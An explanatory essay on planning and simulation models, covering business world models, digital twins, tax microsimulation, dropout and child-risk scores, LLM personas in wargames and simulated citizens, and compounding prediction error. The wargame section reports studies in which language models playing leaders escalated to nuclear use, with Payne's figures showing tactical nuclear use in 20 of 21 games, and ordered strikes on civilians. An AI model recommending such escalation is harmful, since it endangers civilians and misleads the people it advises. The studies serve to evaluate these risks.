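In *Business World Model*, Pang and Sayama (2026) propose a planning model for companies. An executive would state a goal in ordinary language, and the system would simulate possible actions and recommend one. They argue that world models for robots don't transfer to business, because business has no laws comparable to those of physics. Their model describes a company by its customers, products and subscriptions, the relationships between them, and what the company can change.

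A language model interprets the goal, picks the relevant data and explains the answer, while a conventional program does all the calculations. The program applies each permitted action to the customer table, runs the company's prediction models on the altered table and adds up the results. It keeps the exact figures, so people can check the language model's summary against them.

The test case has 965,991 subscriptions. Pang and Sayama asked the system to cut churn among the most frequent 10% of users by at least 0.1 percentage points without losing more than $20,000 in monthly revenue. The system simulated discounts of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and recommended 10%. A 15% discount would also have met the goal, but it would have reduced revenue more.

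The paper calls this recommendation correct, but that can only mean it follows from the simulation, because the paper does not report that anyone offered the discount to real customers. The prediction comes from a logistic regression that estimates churn from how often people use the service, how much variety they consume, how long they have subscribed and what they pay. To simulate a discount, the program lowers the price in the table and recalculates the estimate.

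This simulation treats a difference between customers as the effect of changing the price. For example, some subscribers may pay less per month because they signed up for a year and can't easily leave. If the model has no data on contract type, it could learn that cheaper subscriptions last longer. But a discount wouldn't tie down customers on monthly contracts, so it might reduce churn much less than simulated. The bias could also go the other way, for example if customers who haggle for a lower price are the quickest to leave.

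The company could switch to a better prediction model without changing the rest of the design, because the program accepts any model the company registers, including one trained on a randomised pilot like Ascarza's. Until somebody compares the simulated results with real ones, the case study shows only that the software runs and keeps to its constraints. Pang works at AUTOBUS Lab, which shares its name with the autonomous business system the model is meant to support.

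### Digital twins of machines and bridges

Industrial planners have an advantage over marketers because materials behave more predictably than customers. Engineers can test a part until it breaks, and they know many of the physical laws that govern its wear. A digital twin of a pump combines this knowledge with readings from the pump's sensors, so the operator can compare replacing a bearing now with running it for another month.

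In maintenance, a good forecast often gives an engineer most of what they need to decide what to do. If the digital twin correctly predicts that a bearing will fail within a month, the engineer already knows roughly what a new bearing will do. The maintenance log can still mislead, as the pneumonia records did. If crews replace every bearing that starts to rattle, rattling will look harmless in the log because those bearings are replaced before they fail.

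IBM's *Beyond language* describes systems that simulate thousands of possible histories of a machine, learn how its condition changes, and use the result to compare repairs. As in the Business World Model, language models only read manuals and explain results, while separate models make the predictions. A false reading of a machine's condition is more serious than a false reference in a summary because it could trigger a real repair.

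IBM's main example is Sund & Bælt, the Danish company that manages the Øresund Bridge and other large structures. An IBM engineer says that a digital twin system made inspections simpler and helped the company plan maintenance before things break. IBM sells this software, and its account gives no figures for faults prevented, money saved or years added to a structure's life. Such figures would be hard to produce for one bridge, because nobody can maintain the same bridge both with and without the twin. An operator with hundreds of similar pumps could let the twin schedule maintenance for half of them and compare the results with the other half.

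### Taxes and benefits, household by household

Governments have used tax and benefit microsimulations for decades to plan reforms. These models combine data on real households, usually from a survey or tax records, with the tax law written as computer code. The program calculates what each household pays and receives under the current law and again under a proposed reform. Each household in a survey represents many similar ones, so the program multiplies each household's difference by the number of households it represents, then adds up the results. The European Commission maintains one such model, EUROMOD, for EU countries.

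Suppose a worker earns €30,000 a year and pays no tax on the first €10,000 and 20% on the rest. Her tax is €4,000. A reform raising the rate to 25% would increase it to €5,000. If she represents 1,000 similar workers, the reform would bring in another €1 million a year from them.

The arithmetic is exact because the law determines what people owe. The basic version assumes that everything else stays fixed, so nobody works less, moves abroad, marries, or hires an accountant, and employers don't change wages. Many models also assume that people claim every benefit they are entitled to. The result is a reasonable picture of the day after a reform and a good guide to who gains and who loses, but it isn't a prediction of the effect over five years.

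Economists can use a second model to account for changes in behaviour. If the higher rate leads the worker to earn 2% less, her income falls to €29,400 and her tax is 25% of €19,400, or €4,850. The reform now raises €850 from her, 15% less than in the first calculation. The 2% is the weak point because it isn't in the tax law. An analyst has to estimate it from how people behaved in the past, and confounding can again bias the estimate.

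Economists have long estimated such responses with statistical models of how much people choose to work, and machine learning can help with questions such as who will fail to claim a benefit. Salesforce's AI Economist, a research project of the early 2020s, went further by simulating workers who learned by trial and error how much to work under a given tax, alongside a government that learned which taxes to set. The simulated workers' choices are evidence about real taxpayers only to the extent that their small artificial economy resembles a real one. Language models that play citizens are a newer way to predict how people will respond.

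A minister who receives a single figure for the cost of a reform should ask for two estimates, one that assumes people won't change their behaviour in response and one that includes such changes. The first rests mostly on law and arithmetic, while the difference between the two depends on behavioural estimates that may be badly wrong.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated how likely each middle school pupil was to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools, such as test scores and family income. School counsellors could look up these estimates online when new pupils arrived. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analyses almost a decade of DEWS records, covering more than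 200,000 pupils.

The predictions were good. Nearly 97% of pupils DEWS rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk. The state average is about 90%.

To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used the cut-off between the risk categories. Suppose pupils with a score below 78 are high-risk. A pupil who scores 77.9 and one who scores 78.1 are practically the same, but only the first gets the label that is supposed to bring extra attention. Any jump in graduation at the cut-off is therefore probably an effect of the label. (Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.)

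The estimated jump was 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the label may have helped a good deal or done nothing. The result was no clearer among schools that actively used the system. The estimate also applies only to pupils near a cut-off, so it can't rule out that the warnings did more for pupils at greater risk.

A possible reason is that schools knew who was at risk but lacked the means to help. The state offered training and recommended that schools look at high-risk pupils first. But Liu and colleagues point out that the state didn't prescribe how to respond to a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Without such records, researchers can't tell whether the help didn't work or pupils never received it.

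Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the individual scores were hardly needed. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated by income and race that facts about the school and district, such as size and budget, predict dropout almost as well as facts about the pupil. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for schools or districts would be as reliable and much easier to act on. For example, a state can send money or teachers to five schools without scoring individual pupils.

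The proof by Perdomo and colleagues assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, so a targeting rule only has to avoid the pupils who would be fine anyway. If tutoring helps pupils who are behind in mathematics but not those who have to work nights, individual information could be valuable. But it would have to be information about who responds to tutoring, which a more accurate risk score wouldn't provide. They also warn against applying their findings to places as different as New York City.

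Randomised trials elsewhere are consistent with the idea that warnings need to be paired with help. One trial assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, fewer pupils were chronically absent, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions. Liu and colleagues report that, in a six-year trial at Georgia State University, a programme that used data to guide the advice students received raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the data and the advice together, so most of the gain may have come from the advisers.

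### When past help hides the risk

A risk score can also be wrong about risk, if the people in the data received help. Consider an agency that takes calls about children who may be in danger and wants a model to decide which families to visit first. Here are two kinds of case, with invented figures:

| | Harmed without a visit | Harmed with a visit | Share visited in the past | Harmed in the records |
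|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60% | 15% | 80% | 24% |
| Case B | 30% | 25% | 20% | 29% |

The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the shares of families visited and not visited. For A it is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% = 24%, and for B it is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 30% = 29%. A model trained on the records will rank B as more dangerous, although without a visit A is twice as dangerous. The A families look safe because the agency's past visits succeeded, much as the asthma patients looked safe in the pneumonia records. If the agency follows the model and stops visiting the A families, 60% of their children will come to harm.

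In 2020 Amanda Coston and her colleagues proposed a correction called counterfactual risk assessment. They change what the model has to predict. Its target is no longer what happened to a child, but what would have happened under one specified decision, such as no visit:

risk = P(harm | do(no visit), x)

Engineers estimate this by training the model on families that the agency did not visit. In the example, that gives 60% for A and 30% for B, which ranks them correctly.

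The corrected model also needs a different test. Someone who checks it against the records will see it predict 60% for families in which only 24% of children came to harm, and may conclude that it exaggerates. Coston and her colleagues therefore estimate how it would have performed if nobody had been visited. They combine two methods. The first gives each unvisited family a weight. The agency left only one in five A families unvisited, so each of them counts five times, once for itself and four times for the visited families it resembles. Each unvisited B family counts 1.25 times. The second method uses a model that predicts the outcome directly. The combined estimate is right in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is right.

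The method has the same limits as the adjustment of the patrol figures. It will still underestimate the danger if call handlers acted on something they never recorded, such as panic in a neighbour's voice. It also can't be used for any kind of case that the agency has always visited, and those are likely to be the worst cases.

As with the patrols, ranking by risk works only if the action helps most where the risk is highest. This holds for A and B families, because a visit prevents harm to 45 in every 100 children in A families and 5 in every 100 in B families. But suppose the agency also hears from C families, where the danger is 70% without a visit and 68% with one. Ranking by counterfactual risk would put them at the top of the list, even though a visit would do almost nothing for them. They may need a different kind of help, such as a place in a refuge. The agency would have to estimate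 the effect of each kind of help to find out, as a company does with its offers.

### Digital twins of cities

A city's digital twin combines a detailed map of streets, buildings and drains with live data from sensors. Officials can use it to estimate which streets will flood if a storm overwhelms a pumping station, or how traffic will change if they close a bridge. In an emergency, it could help them compare evacuation routes.

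Such a twin usually contains planning models of very different quality. Flooding is easier to predict than residents' behavior because water runs downhill. Engineers can also run the flood model on a past storm to check whether it floods the right streets. If officials close a road to keep it clear for ambulances, drivers may take the suggested detour, ignore the sign or leave earlier, and engineers can't tell which from a past storm when every road was open. A convincing animation of the water is not evidence that the traffic forecast is accurate.

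A proper evaluation would check the twin's predictions against what happened after officials acted, or compare decisions made with and without the twin. A search found no published evaluation of this kind from 2025 or 2026 for a city or emergency twin, though cities may have run tests that they didn't publish. Emergency services could cheaply do part of this evaluation in an exercise by giving the twin to half of the teams. The exercise would need another way to determine the results of each team's orders, because teams that followed the twin would have an unfair advantage if it also determined the results.

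## Can language models stand in for adversaries, leaders and citizens?

A language model can play a character in a wargame, such as an enemy supply officer deciding what to do after losing a bridge, and give reasons for its decisions. Niewood's suggestion to use AI personas of commanders in Air Force wargames relied on this ability. Researchers have also used language models to play presidents in nuclear crises and members of the public answering surveys.

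### Casting a model in a role

To make a language model play the supply officer, a programmer writes a prompt (the text the model responds to) that describes her, her situation and the decision she faces. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a typical prompt for playing a citizen. The prompt lists facts such as the person's age, religion and household income, adds any earlier survey answers, and tells the model to respond as this specific person without hedging.

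The model doesn't retain earlier turns, so the program records them and puts the relevant parts into each new prompt. The model then picks a move from a menu or describes one of its own. Written rules determine the results, or a second language model narrates them.

All of these design choices can affect the outcome. If the menu's only options are to cross at the ford or retreat, the officer will never build a pontoon bridge, no matter how many times the planners run the game.

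A language model's convincing portrayal of a person is easy to mistake for a prediction of what that person would do. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town, Smallville, whose inhabitants were played by a language model. The characters were asked questions such as what they would do if their breakfast was burning, and 100 people compared how believable the answers were. Four versions of the software had written some of the answers, and people had written others. The evaluation couldn't test whether the answers were correct, because the characters were fictional.

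Suppose a model playing the supply officer sends for pontoons in 70 games out of 100, and experienced officers find all 100 games realistic. Planners can conclude that she might send for pontoons, but not that there is a 70% chance she will, because that figure describes the model. Before using it as a forecast, they would have to compare the model's choices with those of real officers.

### Models and experts in the same crisis

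In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models, all now long out of date, make decisions for countries in a simulated conflict. According to the team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer.

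*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) played the same wargame. Each team advised the American president in a crisis near Taiwan. First it recommended how a US naval force should respond to a crowd of Chinese militia boats, and whether to use a new AI weapon. Then the weapon misfired, causing casualties among the militia, and the team planned what to do next. In the main comparison, each model wrote out a discussion among six team members before choosing.

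GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and with 48 human teams the test could easily miss a gap of 15 percentage points.

The models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. Of the human teams that began with de-escalatory moves, 65% turned aggressive in the second round, compared with 73% to 86% for the models, though the margins of error are wide.

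Language models may be poor at simulating a particular commander. Lamparth and colleagues told the models in some games that everyone on the team was a strict pacifist, and in others that everyone was an aggressive sociopath, but found no significant difference in what the teams did. The simulated team members also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the prompt told them to. Current models may follow role descriptions better, and a buyer can check this cheaply by repeating the comparison.

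All the teams, human and simulated, were playing Americans. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether a model can play the Chinese side.

### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The prompts described one leader as cautious and worried about his image, and the other as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

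On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides acted at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program gave each action a number, such as 80 for major conventional operations, 450 for the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The record of the opponent's behaviour faded over time, except for serious betrayals. Occasionally an accident made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident.

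At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini chose all-out war once. The available actions included eight ways to make concessions or surrender, but no model used any of them.

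Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior sharply. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, well short of nuclear use, to 900. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safely restrained. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

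The models' predictions of one another also failed when the stakes were highest. In one game, GPT-5.2 had been restrained for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would mobilise conventional forces next. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear attack, which an accident escalated into all-out war. Gemini had based its prediction on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, which changed as the deadline approached.

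The 95% figure describes these three models under Payne's rules, which reward escalation. After each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins the game. A leader who answers a nuclear strike with conventional forces therefore loses territory. Escalation has a downside, since fighting wears down both sides' forces, but victory depends on territory, not on how many civilians survive.

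Payne told Axios that he is concerned about models that advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He doesn't expect anyone to let a chatbot launch missiles. When a model advises strategists, how it behaves under a deadline matters even if no human leader would behave the same way.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 make decisions for countries in 90 simulations set in three regions. A separate model narrated the consequences of each turn. Drinkall calls it a "world model", but it is an ordinary language model with instructions. All three decision-making models ordered strikes on civilian targets, which international humanitarian law forbids. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90.

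The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The narrator may have caused some of that increase, because players who read that the war is getting worse may respond with heavier strikes. Drinkall says the results illustrate possible risks and doesn't claim that they predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

### Why do the models escalate?

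Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from those doubts.

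Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both of the 2024 studies, also suspects that the training text is the cause. But The Decoder quotes her as saying "We don't really know why that is" about the models' failure to understand de-escalation. The explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it by comparing models trained on different texts.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of how the games are designed. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided both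 war and demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson admit that they can't settle the question with only a few runs of each version. If a version produces no nuclear use in three games, the true rate could be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Their games also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since his had a menu of moves and clearer goals. Running their own version a thousand times would measure its rate of nuclear use precisely, but wouldn't show which difference mattered.

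They propose an experiment that could separate the effects of the goals and the menu. It would run a few hundred games using one scenario and one version of one model. Players would either move freely or choose from a menu, and their goals would be either self-chosen or assigned. With 75 games for each of the four combinations, each rate of nuclear use would be accurate to within about 11 percentage points. If nuclear use was common only when players had assigned goals, those goals would be responsible. If it was common in all four combinations, neither the goals nor the menu could be the main cause, and the more likely cause would be the model or something else the games shared, such as the scenario.

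To test Panda and Reddie's explanation, researchers would need to change the training, for example by training one copy of a model further on histories of successful compromise and another on Cold War strategy, then running both through the same games. The two explanations could also both be right. Perhaps a model chooses nuclear weapons only when ordered to win, but does so, where a person might offer a trade, because most of its training text about winning such disputes involves threats.

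Payne's results suggest that neither the rules nor the model alone explains how far a game escalates. In a scenario about protecting an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although the rules rewarded escalation. Claude and Gemini went as far as strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game of the same scenario, so the model clearly mattered there. But GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in the scenarios with deadlines.

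Payne suspects that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate. That would fit the 2024 experiment, in which the model without such training was the most escalatory. (Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis the other way round, as if he thought this training caused the escalation.)

### Simulated citizens

Models of citizens are easier to check than models of leaders, because researchers can survey thousands of real people. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and his colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of American survey experiments, in which researchers show people different messages and compare their answers. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that had not been published when the model was trained.

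But predictions can correlate strongly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is perfect. A minister who relied on the model would pick the best message but expect five times its real effect.

Predicting individuals is harder. For Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They also completed surveys, took part in five experiments and played economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each participant, using different amounts of information about them. The table shows how often various methods matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a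 widely used American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

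A model given only a person's demographic details predicts their answers hardly better than a guess that is the same for everyone. Many simulations of the public use only these details because they are cheap to obtain.

The best of these simulations closes about two thirds of the gap between giving everyone the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency, which is a substantial improvement. It can also be described as 92% as accurate as the participants themselves (72.8 divided by 79.5), but this can make it sound better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure.

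The improvement didn't carry over to decisions about money. In the economic games, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger, the simulation with the most information had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for simply predicting that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated people came too close to maximising their earnings. This is a serious limitation for planners, who usually care more about what people will do than about what they say in a survey.

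A simulation can also get the average right but undercount people with extreme views, who can matter most. Suppose support for a curfew, on a scale from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, and anyone below 10 will riot. In a town of 100,000, about 2,300 people would riot. In the study, demographic simulations produced only 70% of the real spread in survey answers. The same shortfall in this example would lead to a prediction of about 200 rioters. Simulations that also used interviews and surveys produced 87% of the spread, which would mean about 1,100 rioters, still fewer than half the true number.

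Minority groups can disappear from simulations for a similar reason. A model that knows little about someone tends to answer like a typical American or a stereotype of the person's group. The demographic simulations agreed with a simulation that had no personal information 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Peng and colleagues had earlier found the same problem, along with lower accuracy for some education and income groups. Richer information also narrowed the gap in accuracy between political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered when they took the survey twice. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

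Across the five experiments, the demographic simulations overestimated the treatments' effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those with interviews and surveys by a factor of 4.9. In one experiment, the treatment had no detectable effect on the real participants but a statistically significant one on the demographic simulations. An official who relied on those simulations might pay for a campaign that does nothing. The simulations did rank the five effects well, with correlations above 0.9, but five experiments are too few to show that they would do so in general.

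A new policy may be even harder, because nobody has written about living under it. The model has to extrapolate from arguments about similar policies, most of which were probably written by people with strong opinions. *Simulating Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making with Generative Agents in Urban Planning* (2024) describes a simulated consultation in which a government presents its proposals, residents give their opinions, and everyone scores each proposal from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the results with answers from university students. Such a comparison can show whether a model reproduces students' opinions of a new bus lane, but it can't test predictions about whether people would take the bus.

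### Foreign leaders and a Chinese command staff

The best simulations of citizens depended on detailed information that each person had provided voluntarily. China's generals are unlikely to volunteer such information, for example in a two-hour interview. A planner could use their speeches and articles, but public statements are meant to influence an adversary and can overstate resolve, as Panda and Reddie point out about nuclear policy.

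*InterviewSim* (2026) tries to simulate real people from publicly available interviews. Its review of earlier work concludes that researchers still lack the data and an agreed method to evaluate simulations of real individuals on a large scale. A search found no published study that compared a simulated foreign leader or Chinese command staff with decisions the real ones later made, though intelligence agencies may have run such tests in secret.

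The indirect evidence is discouraging. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model of Napoleon that gets his most famous decision right may therefore be repeating the historical record. They also cite research by Hannah Waight and others, who found that models answer more favorably about a government that tightly controls the press when asked in that country's language. A simulated Chinese staff might behave differently in Chinese and in English, and planners have no obvious way to tell which version is closer to the real staff.

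Even perfect data would leave some uncertainty. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a fair coin or an opponent in rock, paper, scissors. After a thousand tosses, we can know that the coin lands heads half the time but still can't predict the next toss. An enemy commander also has a good reason to be unpredictable.

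Simulated commanders can still help planners generate ideas. A researcher writing in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* supplies a language model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then uses it to study scenarios such as an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030. The stated goal is to explore possibilities rather than predict outcomes. For example, if a simulated supply officer requests pontoons, planners who hadn't considered them can check whether the enemy has any.

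League and Dawson add a reason to study AI players that doesn't depend on how well they imitate people. Governments may come to rely on models for advice in a crisis. Planners who know which model an adversary consults could run it through a wargame to learn something about the advice the adversary's leaders are getting, though not whether they will take it.

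## What goes wrong when a plan takes a model beyond its data?

Planners often most want predictions for plans that nobody has tried, but they also have the least data on these plans. Suppose a headquarters has records of 2,000 supply convoys, all of which had 5 to 20 trucks and travelled by day. The staff are considering sending 60 trucks at night. A model trained on these records will return an arrival time for this plan that looks just like its predictions for ordinary convoys.

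Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model learned from and those in which people use it. Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the actions and situations a plan would involve. With good coverage, an analyst can often correct for a shift. For example, if convoys lose 2% of their loads in summer and 10% in winter, and 80% of the records are from summer, the average loss in the records is 3.6%. That is far too low for a winter campaign, but the analyst can use the 10% from the winter records instead. The analyst can't make the same correction for a convoy of 60 trucks at night, because the records contain no such convoys.

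A database usually covers fewer situations than its size suggests, because a plan's result depends on combinations of circumstances. Twenty yes-or-no circumstances, such as rain, darkness or a damaged bridge, can combine in more than a million ways, so 100,000 records would miss over 90% of them. People can also make conditions differ from those in the data by reacting to the plan, for example if the enemy starts watching the road at night.

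### How a model fills a gap

If the data contain no case of an action in some kind of situation, they put no limit on what it would lead to there. In the patrol example, suppose commanders had patrolled every high-threat district. Without patrols, the attack rate in those districts could be anything from 0% to 100%. In the low-threat districts it is 10%, and each kind makes up half the province, so the overall rate without patrols is somewhere between these two figures:

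lowest: 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 10% = 5%

highest: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55%

With patrols everywhere the rate is 22.5%. As far as the data show, patrols might prevent most attacks or cause most of them.

When a plan goes beyond the data, a learned model still returns a single figure, which depends on assumptions built into its design. Suppose the recorded convoys had at most 25 trucks, and each truck took one minute to cross a ford. Two formulas could fit these records perfectly, with one predicting that 60 trucks will cross in an hour and the other that the bank will turn to mud after 25 trucks, leaving 35 stranded. Most training methods would produce the first formula because it is simpler. Preferring simpler formulas is sensible, but it provides no evidence about whether the bank will hold.

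Driving models have a similar problem with crashes. According to *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a world model trained mostly on routine driving can generate a realistic video in which an impending collision turns into something harmless. A program that used the model to compare two manoeuvres might then rate both as safe. When the researchers trained a model on videos of real accidents as well as routine driving, it chose better manoeuvres in difficult scenarios than the baseline model did. They warn that such a model must not start treating ordinary traffic as dangerous. Their remedy also requires many recordings of accidents, and planning staffs rarely have that many recordings of the disasters they want to avoid.

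A model may correctly predict that a plan will fail but be wrong about how. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares robots' failures, some in a simulator and some in the real world, with the failures that world models generate for the same tasks. In one simulator example, the robot went wrong while placing the third bowl on a stack, but the world model showed it failing to pick up the first. An engineer who relied on the model would have worked on the robot's grip instead of the actual problem. The paper's examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

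A small change in the task can take a model beyond its data. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two robot controllers, Octo and RT-1-X, in a simulator. They first used standard instructions to place one object on another, then changed the preposition, for example to "right of", or turned the object round. Octo's rate of successful grasps fell from 46.5% to 9.3%, while RT-1-X's rose from 9.1% to 14.7%, overtaking Octo's. Both controllers choose movements without predicting consequences, but a buyer comparing planning models faces the same risk that the best model on familiar cases will not be the best on new ones.

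### How small errors accumulate

An error at one step of a rollout can affect all the later ones. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step run contains no error is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

To raise that to 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

One prediction error often makes another more likely. If a model wrongly puts a convoy on a flooded road, its next prediction starts from a situation that may not appear anywhere in its data. But some errors disappear. A ten-minute error in a convoy's predicted arrival at a checkpoint won't affect its predicted departure if the convoy has to wait there until dawn anyway.

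Reinforcement learning researchers have a standard bound, often called the simulation lemma, on how much such errors can distort a plan's estimated value. Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states at any step. Suppose the plan's value is between 0 and 1 and depends only on how things stand after H steps. Then

|V_model − V_true| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

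With an ε of 0.02 and 50 steps, the middle expression is 64%, so a plan with a predicted 70% chance of success could have an actual chance as low as 6%. The simpler bound on the right grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The error can grow faster if the plan earns something at every step. Say a plan scores up to one point for each day that a besieged town has enough food. The model's score for day 1 can be wrong by ε, its score for day 2 by 2ε, and so on, which adds up to

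|V_model − V_true| ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2

The total can be wrong by 1.1 points out of 10 for a 10-day plan and by 25.5 points out of 50 for a 50-day plan, so a plan five times as long has about 23 times the possible error.

These are worst cases, and real errors may be much smaller. But the bound holds only if ε bounds the model's error in the states the plan leads to. Engineers usually measure a model's error on records held back from training, which resemble the training records. A model with a 2% error on daytime convoys could have a larger error for 60 trucks at night.

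Experiments with robots show that a model's predictions can get worse over long runs, with some exceptions. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) replayed 100 recorded actions at a time through several world models. In several cases, one type began to differ substantially from the recordings at step 50, and by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three of the longest tasks. The researchers' own model stayed more accurate, but they compared the models by eye on a handful of examples. Within the range they tested, robots trained on longer simulated runs also performed better. The researchers suggest that longer runs more often reach a success that the robot can learn from.

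In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the model predicted one step at a time, performance dropped clearly as simulated runs grew from one step to five. Predicting the whole sequence at once largely avoided this drop, because the model never had to use its own predictions as input. To do this for a military campaign, engineers would need records of many whole campaigns, which are much scarcer than records of single days.

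*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) objects that the term "compounding error" doesn't specify what kind of error compounds. It distinguishes between describing a motion by position, speed and acceleration and reproducing the forces and constraints behind it, such as friction and mass. For instance, a model might learn how trucks usually slow down for a bend and then show one slowing down just as smoothly on ice. If this explanation is right, making each frame slightly more accurate may not help much, because the model lacks the constraint that matters in the new situation.

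### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

A program that searches many plans for the one with the best predicted result will tend to pick one whose prediction is too high, which researchers call model exploitation. When a staff asks about only one plan, the prediction may be too high or too low.

Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all really worth 0.50. For 900 familiar plans, the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. For the other 100, which are unfamiliar, it is 0.20. The errors average zero in both groups, so the model has no overall bias. The largest of 900 random errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 100 about 2.5, so the best-looking plans have these estimates:

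best familiar plan: 0.50 + 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.66

best unfamiliar plan: 0.50 + 2.5 × 0.20 = 1.00

The search therefore picks the unfamiliar plan. This is the expected result, since about 21 of the 100 unfamiliar plans will look better than the best familiar one.

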